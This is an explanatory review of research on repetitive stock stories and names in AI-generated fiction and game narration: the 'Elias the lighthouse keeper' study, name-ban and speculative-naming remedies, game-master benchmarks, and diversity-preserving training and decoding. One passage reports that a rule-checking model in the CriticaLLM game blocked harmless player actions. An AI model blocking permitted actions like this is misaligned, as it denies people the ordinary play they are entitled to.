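A game developer who runs an open model could drop the template, but Yun and colleagues found that doing so made the template-trained model's answers to 805 general questions worse, even when a reward model picked the best of up to 32 attempts. The version fine-tuned on bare requests gave better answers than the template-trained model did with or without the template, and its stories were at least slightly more varied than those written with the template. Only developers who can do the fine-tuning themselves have that option, and their narrator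 would still need some way to detect where the player's turn ends.

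## Elias the lighthouse keeper: tracing a stock story to training data

OLMo's published data can also help trace a single stock character, much as Aurora found Count Grey in AI Dungeon's training file. The best-known stock character of 2026 is Elias, who usually keeps a lighthouse. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that software engineer Daniel May found almost no Google searches for "Elias Thorne" before late 2025 and a sharp rise in early 2026. By then, Elias had spread from chatbots to self-published books and YouTube videos.

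Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured how often models tell this story and then looked for its source.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Four models each answered five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times per request. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo Think. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% contained the name Elias. Claude called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

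To find the stock words, the researchers had a small model list each story's first names, settings and professions. They split the lists into single words, kept the word from each category that was most common across the whole collection, and dropped words that fewer than half of the models had used. After removing some incoherent entries, they had 663 words.

They then used changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding where a curve changes abruptly, to separate the most common words from the rest. Among settings, "lighthouse" appeared in 10,233 stories and the next most common, "village", in 4,155, so "lighthouse" was the only setting on the final list of 11 words. The other ten were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

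*Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) quotes Hamilton as saying of the models, "They all tend to write the exact same one." The plots were not identical, though, and the names differed between models. Gemini wrote "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude only 9 times, while GPT tended to use Mara and OLMo tended to use Elara. A player who switched from Gemini to Claude would probably see Elias much less often but still encounter the lighthouse.

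A bare request for a story leaves every choice to the model, while a game usually supplies at least a setting. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts but gave no figures.

### Novels, web text and post-training

Hamilton and Mimno checked whether human writers also favor lighthouses, which would be the simplest explanation for the models' use of them. They searched 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and 272,600 amateur stories from WritingPrompts. Only 50 of the amateur stories, or 0.02%, contained an Elias.

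They next searched OLMo's training data, using a classifier to pick out the fiction. In a test, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were not fiction. The table shows how often some of the words appear per million words.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Stories by all four models | Stories by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 | 893 |
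| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 | 1,959 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 | 272 |

The name "Elias" is about 20 times as common in the post-training stories as in novels, so post-training is the most likely source of the name for OLMo. But it is 46 times more common in the models' output than in the post-training stories. That figure compares stories from four models with OLMo's data alone, since the other three companies' data are secret. A fairer comparison uses only OLMo's own stories, which contain "Elias" 17 times as often as the post-training stories do, "Elara" 61 times as often and "lighthouse" 194 times as often.

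Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. Probably even fewer resemble the lighthouse story. "Mayor" is no more common in these stories than in novels, so some of the 3,053 may simply mention a mayor.

The share of stories with at least one of the stock words rises from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The supervised fine-tuning data still has the largest number of these stories. If OLMo reproduced the frequencies in its training data, at most about one in nine of its stories would contain a stock word.

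The last increase, to 10.9%, is less informative than it looks because it mostly reflects one unusual set. Judging by the counts, nearly all of the stories in the reinforcement learning data come from two sets. In one, made up of instructions with several constraints, 20.4% of the 1,650 stories contain a stock word. In the other, a general mix, 1.9% do. Reinforcement learning also rewards text that the model writes itself, so OLMo would not have learned to imitate these stories directly.

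The DPO figure has a different weakness, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs would do little to make the model write about lighthouses more.

### Did training favour the safest stories?

Hamilton and Mimno sorted the post-training stories by topic and found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Several topics often included adult content or crude humour. The finished OLMo seldom writes such material. As a question for future work, Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment may teach models to prefer the "safest" samples they have seen, which would leave the harmless lighthouse keeper as one of the few acceptable choices. Gizmodo reported that safety guardrails might be responsible, but the study did not test this.

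Consistent with the idea, the source with the highest share of stock words in Hamilton and Mimno's list is drawn from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety data. Its share is 22.8%, compared with 2.6% for stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

This is suggestive at most. The 22.8% is 23 stories out of 101, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Those 23 are also less than 1% of the stories with stock words. The constraint-following set isn't safety data but has nearly as high a rate, so something other than safety may explain both rates.

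The training data the Allen Institute built for OLMo also fits the conjecture poorly. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), safety prompts made up about 4% of the supervised data for the Think model and 6% of the DPO data, and the reinforcement learning data had no safety category. In each DPO pair, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer, so DPO trained OLMo to prefer the stronger model's writing, whether or not it was safer. Both answers also responded to the same prompt, so DPO never compared a lighthouse story written for one request with an adult story written for another.

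A simpler explanation is that the relevant figure is how often lighthouses appear in stories written for open requests, rather than in all the training stories. People who want fan fiction usually name the characters, and a model trained on those requests and stories learns to write about those characters when asked. "Write a story" doesn't specify any characters, so the model will draw mainly on stories that followed similarly open requests. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training stories answer requests for particular characters, and 50 answer open requests. If 38 of those 50 contain a lighthouse and none of the other 950 do, lighthouses appear in 3.8% of all the stories but in 76% of the relevant ones.

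Hamilton and Mimno did not break down their counts by type of request, so this explanation is also untested. But they did find lighthouse stories concentrated in the topics made up of generic fiction, which is consistent with it. Typicality bias could then make the most familiar open-ended story even more dominant, and whatever made OLMo's endings calmer during post-training might also favour a quiet character like a lighthouse keeper. Both effects could occur without the model avoiding anything unsafe.

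### How to test the conjecture

The easiest first step would be to send the five requests to OLMo's saved checkpoints. Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished model, so their results don't show whether Elara and the lighthouse became dominant during supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning.

Testing the role of safety training would require retraining the model, which outside researchers can do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeated OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and *WildTrace* (2026) ran all three post-training stages, using eight GPUs for DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) did part of what the test requires by removing from OLMo's supervised data the WildGuardMix examples and the replies that open with a refusal. It did this to test new safety data, and did not examine stories.

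Researchers could test whether safety training makes a model draw on its safest samples by planting two rare names in the training data. Ottoline would appear in 500 clean stories and Peregrine in 500 adult ones, with both sets written in response to equally open requests. The researchers would train one model with the safety examples and another with ordinary examples in their place, then ask each for thousands of stories. If the hypothesis is right, Ottoline's lead over Peregrine should be much larger in the model trained with the safety examples. If the lead is the same in both, the safety examples aren't responsible for it.

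The replacement examples would need to be chosen carefully. *How I Aligned Your Model* added harmless short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain", because almost all such requests in its safety data were otherwise paired with refusals. "Write a story" has the same form, so a model might become cautious about it simply because it is short.

Another useful experiment would be to retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories. If Elara and the lighthouse disappeared, those stories would be the source. If another character became just as common in their place, the stories would explain which character OLMo repeats, but not why it repeats one so often.

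### What happens when a developer bans Elias

A developer who can't retrain the model might forbid the name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested this and other remedies on 20 models and model variants. The models wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, mostly around five given pictures or words, and the researchers extracted 88,919 characters from them.

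Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

chance = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, and N is the total number of characters. If four of ten characters are called Mara, two are called Elias and the rest all have different names, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 16%. The researchers split the total into known names, which each belonged to at least 2% of the characters in a model's ordinary stories, and new names, which are all the others. This shows whether a remedy removes repetition or moves it to other names.

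The table gives averages across models. The last column gives the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in US records of real names.

| Method | Shared known name | Shared new name | Characters with the most common name | Real English names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.0% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 52.2% |
| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 20.2% |
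| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 37.7% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 43.7% |

When certain names are banned, models start to repeat others. Ministral's most common name was Elias before the ban, given to 30 characters, and Veyra under it, given to 42. Gemini named 75 characters Elias before the ban, then named 19 Zorion and 19 Thalric under it. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named anyone, became more repetitive under the ban and named 78 characters Zorvath.

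On average, a ban cut the total chance of a shared name from about 7.2% to 1.6%, and new names made up for less than a fifth of the drop in known ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a ban merely displaces the repetition. The more consistent drawback is that the names stop sounding real. That may not matter in a fantasy game, but a name like Zorvath would be out of place in a story about a modern fishing village.

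A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change was small enough to be due to chance. Letting models reason before writing did not help either.

The method that worked best, speculative naming, separates the name from the story. The model first writes the story with placeholders for its characters, then proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability, as in verbalized sampling. A program scores each name by its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is higher. It then picks a set at random, with weights given by

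weight = stated probability × exp(−λ × total score)

Suppose the old woman at the inn could be named Mara, with a stated probability of 0.6, or Oda, with 0.4. In earlier stories, 17% of characters were named Mara and none were named Oda. With λ at 10, Mara's weight is 0.6 × exp(−1.7) = 0.11 and Oda's is 0.4, so the program picks Mara about 22% of the time. The strict version instead takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%.

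Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the five proposals. With λ at 0, which ignores past use, they cut the chance of a shared name by 89%, and the strict version cut it by 95%. Recording past use still mattered in a long run. Without it, one Qwen model named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout 209 stories.

The 95% somewhat overstates the result, because the count treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When the researchers compared only first names, the strict version and the reviewer scored almost the same, at 1.00% and 1.08%. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the strict version's names more natural than the ordinary ones in six of the eight pairs where they reached a decision, which is too few pairs to rule out chance.

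Speculative naming used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request, compared with 1.3 times for the ban. Speculative naming also changes only the names. When the models were given no pictures or words, their stories became more alike whatever the characters were called, with an average embedding similarity of 0.31 compared with 0.27. A game that used the method could therefore still repeat the lighthouse keeper story with a different name each time.

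## Language models as game masters: repetition during play

Most of the stories compared so far were written by models in one go, without interruption from a player. A game master, or dungeon master, has to keep a story fresh for hours, and there is less evidence about how well models do this. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, conclude that researchers know much less about how systems adapt over long play than about how they play games with fixed rules.

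### Two hundred plots for the same heroes

CriticaLLM is a program in which a language model runs a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons. The model invents a plot and leads the players through three rooms to a final boss, while a second model rejects actions that break the rules or don't fit the story. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new game would bring a new story. They had four models write 200 opening plots each, always with the same theme and heroes, then removed proper nouns and very common words and measured the embedding similarity between the plots.

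The average was above 0.7 for every model. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 repeated itself much less than Mistral Small or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each model also wrote 200 antagonists, which varied more than the plots.

The study had no human baseline, so the 0.7 figure doesn't show that models are less inventive than human game masters. People given the same theme and heroes would also write similar plots. The comparison between models is sounder because all four had the same task. It favours Gemma over Llama for a developer who wants variety, if their plots are equally good, but the study didn't measure plot quality.

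Players can make sessions differ even when the plots are similar, but of nine experienced players who tried CriticaLLM, seven answered "rather no" when asked about interesting surprises, and six felt that their choices had little or no impact. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this to the narrator model receiving only summaries and the last three phases of play, and to the conflict between keeping to the original plot and adapting it. CriticaLLM's second model also blocked some harmless ideas. For example, it stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical.

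### Props that keep coming back

In *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models in sessions where a user describes a mood or a problem and the model turns it into a story that the two play out over many turns. The model can also make interactive on-screen props, such as a letter to unfold or a cipher to solve. Over a full session, models soon reused the same visual ideas and the same ways of handling a prop.

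To limit this, the program tags each new prop with its type, visual style, content and form of interaction. It then compares these tags with those of each of the last six props:

similarity = shared tags / different tags in the two sets combined + 0.2 if the content matches + 0.2 if the interaction matches

The maximum score is 1. The program also scores how many words the two props' descriptions share, and uses whichever score is higher. If any of the six comparisons scores above 0.58, the program prompts the model once more, naming the closest earlier prop. The program accepts the second version only if it scores lower. Otherwise it keeps the first version and logs the repeat.

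Suppose the player at the inn has opened a letter, tagged "letter, paper, document, click", and the model then makes a page from a ship's log, tagged "logbook, paper, document, click". The two props share three of their five distinct tags, so the score is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, and the model has to try again. It next makes a torn love letter that the player pieces together, tagged "letter, paper, memory, drag". This prop shares two of six distinct tags with the first letter and scores 0.33, which is low enough unless the descriptions use many of the same words. The check allows props that look alike if the player finds something new in them and handles them differently.

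In pilot sessions, a threshold of 0.5 flagged too many harmless resemblances, and 0.7 missed near-copies. The check still accepts a second attempt that lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, and it lets a prop return once six others have followed it. Huang and colleagues don't report how often each model triggered the check, so their results can't show which models repeat props most.

Other rules are meant to keep the plot moving. If a user makes the same choice twice within eight messages, the program forces a change of scene, and from the eighth exchange it requires a development such as a new location or a revelation. Even so, an audit of eight sessions with the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found stalled scenes in six. The rules may also make stories more alike, because they push every story towards a major change at about the same point.

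Nine models each told stories to eight simulated users, and three judge models scored the results from 1 to 5. Story quality averaged 3.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.17 for GPT-5.4, 2.56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.43 for Qwen3.5. Surprise was the lowest or joint lowest of the seven story scores for six of the nine models. Twelve people who played through their own stories tended to rate surprise higher than the judge models did, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a twist means more to someone who helped bring it about.

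The stories often comforted the user too early. One simulated user was a doctoral student ashamed of being unable to write, and Sonnet's story turned the shame into a task to manage. As with the uniformly positive book reviews, helpfulness training is a more likely cause than safety training.

### Branches that merge

A game's design can also reduce variety, whichever model writes it. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write six branching games in advance, and 8,167 Xbox users then played them. Most decisions offer four options. The program that generated the games compared each new option with earlier ones on the same path and replaced any that were too similar.

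If a game offers four options at each of four decisions, its first story day can end in 256 ways. Four more decisions would bring the total to 65,536. To keep the story coherent and manageable, the program sorts the first day's endings into four broad groups and continues each ending in a way that fits its group. If the groups are equal in size, 64 different endings continue in the same general direction. A player who befriended the old woman at the inn and one who burned the inn down might both start the next day hunting for the black ship.

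The average embedding distance between branches dropped at this point, and the stories spread out again the next day. GPT-4o wrote the text both before and after the drop, so its safety training can't explain the change. Safety screening also left plenty of conflict in the games. A filter detected violence in 31.5% of 3,982 generated items, nearly all of it at the lower levels, and the researchers approved the content after reviewing it.

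The program also wrote up to 36 wordings of each option, with more for the decisions that most players would reach. Different players therefore see the same option worded differently, but it leads to the same events.

When players can type anything, a game's author doesn't plan the branches in advance and can't easily see where different playthroughs converge. *ELSEWISE* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows this. The author chooses an aspect of the story, such as what the old woman says about the ship, and lists possible values, such as truth, lie and silence. A language model labels every round of many playthroughs, and the tool groups playthroughs that have the same label in the same round. If twenty playthroughs all reach "truth" in round three, the scene is turning out the same way whatever the player does.

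The researchers illustrate this with an author who wants players to make a duckling stand up to a goose, but players seldom do. The display shows that the duckling's mother discourages the duckling in almost every round, so the author rewrites her description. Here the repetition comes from the author's instructions, and the author can fix it without changing the model.

Twelve authors tried the tool and a simpler version that only let them play their own games. They rated how well they could anticipate players' stories at a median of 6 out of 7 with the full tool and 3.5 with the simpler one. However, all the players in the full tool were language models. If these behave more alike than people do, the display will show more convergence than human players would produce.

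Authors sometimes want playthroughs to converge. One participant had the tool label each scene by how likely a player would be to buy the game, then tried to steer most playthroughs towards scenes labelled "very likely".

### Variety against consistency

A narrator that lets players do anything may soon contradict itself. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film synopses into games, each with a list of starting facts and plot rules, such as that a betrayal must follow an alliance. One model narrated, a second played a character who tried to skip ahead or test the story's limits, and a third checked every passage. A game ended at the first confirmed conflict, after 100 turns, or when the story had met all its goals.

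| Narrator | Average turns | Share of the plot covered | Games in which the narrator ignored the player's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest but covered the least of the plot. DeepSeek covered about three times as much per turn. When little happens in a story, the narrator has fewer events to contradict. Similarly, a chatbot of 2015 could answer almost anything with "I don't know". GPT-5.2 also ignored the player's action in more games than any other model, although its longer games gave it more chances to do so. A developer who chose a narrator only for its consistency might end up with a dull one.

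Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini brought a similar trade-off. It reduced the share of games that broke a plot rule from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored the player from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues think the system's summaries lose the details of what the player did. With cooperative players, GPT-4o-mini's games lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but none of those games met all of its plot goals.

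The benchmark doesn't measure variety, and a perfect narrator would take everyone who plays a given film through the same required events. But its rules don't restrict how the narrator words them. Variety and consistency conflict more directly over plot than over wording, because the player can't prevent any event the author requires.

### What players add

Players can also add variety. In *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative*, Peng, Quaye and colleagues (2024) had 28 people play a text game in which a bomb destroys a village after 30 steps. The day then restarts, and the player tries again to stop the bomb. The designers fixed the places, objects and intended solutions, while GPT-4 generated the dialogue for five characters.

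The researchers used GPT-4 to summarise each player's strategies and compare them with the designers' own playthroughs. The players came up with 53 strategies that the designers had not planned, 43 of them unique. One player asked the wizard Merlin for a lesson in fire magic as a distraction, then tried to steal his bomb disposal kit. Another offered to help the villain Moriarty in order to make him talk. Only four of the new strategies occurred to more than one player.

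Players enjoyed that events differed after each explosion, but about a tenth of them noticed repetitive replies. The researchers attribute the repetition partly to prompts that made some characters too guarded.

Not all of the 53 strategies that players tried worked. Merlin, for example, refused to give up the kit without evidence. Players also contributed unevenly. Of the 26 who said they liked mastering difficult games, 17 produced 50 new strategies and the other nine produced none. A game that relies on its players for variety may therefore stay repetitive for those who wait for the narrator to lead.

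### When the model supplies the idea

Stories can become more alike when people develop them from a model's starting ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one short idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

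Access to five ideas raised ratings of a story's novelty by 8.1% and of its usefulness, which included how publishable it seemed, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most. But access to one idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group, on a 100-point scale. This shift is small, though it equals about 11% of the range of scores among people who wrote alone. Access to five ideas made a story 0.72 points more similar.

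Later research has mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one outlying study. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more similar ideas.

The effect may depend on how the AI helps. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI personas and found no significant increase in similarity. It had only 97 stories, but the estimated change in similarity with one AI idea was −0.49, with a standard error of 0.5, so an increase as large as the original 0.87 is unlikely. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people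 and models passed stories on over many rounds. Model-only groups started with the most varied stories and then lost variety, while mixed groups gained variety and finished with the most.

The number of people using the model matters too. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, calculate the diversity of a whole population's stories when a share x of its writers use the same model:

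diversity = (1 − x)² × D(unaided) + x² × D(aided) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

D measures diversity as the average difference between two stories. Suppose this difference averages 0.2 when both writers use the model and 0.6 when only one or neither does. If half the writers use the model, D falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, but if everyone uses it, D falls to 0.2. Games with a single AI narrator are always like the case where everyone uses the model.

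In one experiment, people wrote stories of three to five sentences, either alone or with a Qwen model. When everyone used the model, stories written jointly varied more than stories copied straight from the model, but less than stories people wrote alone. More detailed interaction and a mix of models or personas reduced this loss of variety. An interactive story involves the player at every turn, and AI Dungeon can already switch models during play, so a game may lose less variety than these short stories did. No one has tested this by having many people play the same adventure with a model and with a human game master.

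## Training and decoding methods meant to restore variety

Changing the prompt or the temperature leaves the model itself unchanged, and neither has reliably made stories more varied. Some researchers have instead changed preference tuning so that a model learns more from unusual answers. Others have changed decoding so that the choice of each word depends on more than the assistant's own probabilities.

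### Giving unusual stories more weight

Ordinary DPO gives every pair of stories the same weight. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's loss by the preferred story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. The distance can be in meaning, style or both.

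Suppose four people write about the harbour inn, and their stories have deviations of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. The method rescales these so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It then scales them to add up to four, the number of stories, which gives weights of 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. A pair won by the fourth story, in which the old woman is a ghost, therefore counts four times as much as a pair won by the second, while a pair won by the first, the most typical story, doesn't count.

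The stories came from WritingPrompts, and readers' upvotes decided which story in a pair was better. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. For these prompts, the method is the same as ordinary DPO, because the two stories are equally far from each other and both get a weight of 1.

Each trained model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, wrote stories that varied in meaning almost as much as the human ones and scored only slightly below GPT-4o's in quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss in quality. A model that predicts upvotes produced the quality scores, and its predictions correlated only moderately with the real votes, at 0.51.

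Five of the authors also compared sets of stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's sets more diverse than GPT-4o's every time. Against ordinary DPO, they judged the new model's sets more diverse 62% of the time and DPO's 26%, but their agreement here was low (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They found no significant difference in quality between those two models. They read summaries instead of full stories, so they were mostly comparing plots.

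One prompt was about a new king who is shaking. GPT-4o wrote three stories about a nervous heir or king and one about a nervous manager. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets marine spirits while diving, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These plots differ, but two have no obvious connection to a king, so some of the variety may come from following the prompt less closely.

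The weighting explains only part of the gap in variety with GPT-4o. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the same human stories also produced more variety than any of the commercial assistants tested. Chung and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained varied stories for each prompt.

### Preferring rare good answers to common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, a method that changes how preference pairs are chosen instead of how they are weighted. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Answers within a set percentage of the top of the score range count as good, and those within the same percentage of the bottom count as bad. DivPO then pairs the rarest good answer with the most common bad one.

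Here are five invented openings for the scene at the inn:

| Opening | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain taps at the shutters | 10 | 30% |
| A stranger comes in | 9 | 25% |
| A goat is asleep on the bar | 8 | 2% |
| Everybody at the inn is happy | 2 | 15% |
| The inn inn the of inn | 0 | 1% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, commonly the best and the worst, so that it learns to prefer the better one. DivPO instead pairs the least common good answer with the most common bad one, so that the model also learns to prefer variety. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, answers scoring 7 or more count as good and those scoring 3 or less count as bad. Latitude had a similar aim when it used DPO against clichés in AI Dungeon, but it relied on users' preferences to penalise common phrases, while DivPO measures how common an answer is.

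The largest gains were on very short answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to invent people, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. On average, 24% of its names, cities and jobs were distinct. DPO on answers generated during training lowered this share to 9%, while the equivalent version of DivPO raised it to 54% with no loss in the quality score.

The paper's main result for stories comes from a test in which models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and 6.4% lower in quality. An unmodified Llama, not the model trained with DivPO, then expanded the lists into one-paragraph stories. The stories from DivPO's lists used 814 different words, 15% more than the 708 from DPO's, and their quality was about 2% lower. A word count can't show whether the plots differed.

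Chung and colleagues compared their method with DivPO on limited samples of their Reddit stories. Their method produced more variety, while DivPO often scored slightly higher on quality. The quality of their method's stories dropped when each prompt had at most four stories in the training data, probably because more pairs then had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but somewhat reduced variety.

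### Does tuning have to narrow a model?

Many researchers treat the loss of variety as a built-in effect of tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this for supervised fine-tuning, using a ratio:

ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two target answers match

The target is whatever the model is supposed to imitate, such as human writers. If two human writers give the old woman the same name 5% of the time, and two runs of a model do so 10% of the time, the ratio of the model's rate to the target's is 2. A ratio above 1 means the model's output varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

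Four small instruction-tuned models answered survey questions as members of various demographic groups. Three began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on at least about 3,000 real answers, all four came within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, where the ratio compares the structure of programs, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. Fine-tuning on only a little data could move the ratio further from 1. One Qwen model's ratio on a US survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

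The paper also proves that the two chances of a match can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, they differ by at most 10 percentage points. This guarantee is weak for stories because the divergence adds up over the whole text. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token story has a divergence of 5, which gives a limit of about 2.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

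Stories would therefore need their own experiment. In a suggestive result from Chung and colleagues, models given only supervised fine-tuning on human stories wrote more varied stories than commercial assistants did, but less varied ones than the human stories. Part of the shortfall may come from decoding, since top-k and top-p sampling exclude rare words.

These findings contradict the claim that all tuning must narrow a model's output. They don't show that preference tuning preserves variety, because it aims for high rewards rather than faithful imitation, and according to the paper it still narrows output as preference data grows. A model that perfectly imitated a narrow source would also be just as narrow as that source, and OLMo's Think model learned from the answers of just two other models.

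### Letting a base model choose some of the words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* introduces BACo, which runs a base model and its assistant version together and chooses which one generates each token. In the best variant, the base model generates the token only if its own most likely token has a probability below a threshold and the assistant's most likely token is not punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the assistant generates it.

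With a threshold of 30%, for example, the base model picks the name after "My name is", because its most likely name has a probability of only 20%. After "The old woman put down her", the base model gives "cup" a probability of 85%, so the assistant writes the word. The base model therefore writes mainly where many words would fit. It contributes most at the start of a reply and less as the text goes on.

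Across chat requests, dialogue and creative writing, BACo improved a combined score for diversity and quality by 21.3% over the best alternatives. Human raters found its answers more diverse than the assistant's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another, and rated their quality higher. On longer stories, BACo varied the turning points and emotional intensity more than the assistant did at similar quality, but quality was measured by how predictable the text was to the assistant, which is a poor test of a plot. If the threshold is too high, replies tend to stop early.

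Peeperkorn and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities instead of switching between them. Their method, conformative decoding, first applies top-p to the assistant's probabilities, then scores each remaining token:

score = γ × log p(assistant) + (1 − γ) × log p(base)

Suppose the assistant gives Mara 80%, Ysolde 12%, Bridget 5% and Anneke 3%, while the base model gives each of them 20%. With p at 0.95, top-p keeps only the first three names, so Anneke can't be chosen, whatever probability the base model gives her. With γ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, Mara gets 61%, Ysolde 24% and Bridget 15%. Under top-p alone, Mara would have had 82%.

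On the 53 story prompts that Peeperkorn and colleagues had used to compare training stages, the method made stories for the same prompt more varied in four of five models, while quality held steady or rose slightly. They call the gains "significant but modest". In the fifth model, Llama 3.1, variety within a prompt didn't rise, and variety of wording fell. They didn't have human readers judge the stories, partly because comparing many long narratives is exhausting.

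Both methods need access to a base model and have to run two models at once, so a game built on a closed commercial assistant can't use them.

### Steering away from earlier branches

Avoidance decoding needs only one model. The model writes several versions of a story in turn, and the method penalises words that would bring the new version close to an earlier one. Park and colleagues measure this similarity in two ways. The first compares the model's internal representation of a candidate word with its representations of the words in earlier versions. The second compares the embedding of the whole text so far with those of the earlier versions. The method gives more weight to the first measure at the start of a story, to vary the basic ideas, and more to the second later.

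Each candidate gets the score

score = (1 − α) × probability − α × β × highest similarity to an earlier version

and the method always picks the top score, with no random draw. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 2. After "The old woman", "smiled" has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8, while "spat" has 0.3 and 0.3. "Smiled" scores 0.30 − 0.64 = −0.34 and "spat" scores 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, so the old woman spits.

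Park and colleagues generated 15 versions of a story, each 200 tokens long, for each of 20 prompts. With a Mistral model on one set of prompts, the average embedding similarity between versions was 28 out of 100 for their avoidance method and 47 for top-p sampling. A language model rated diversity at 65 out of 100 for the avoidance stories and 23 for stories from top-k sampling.

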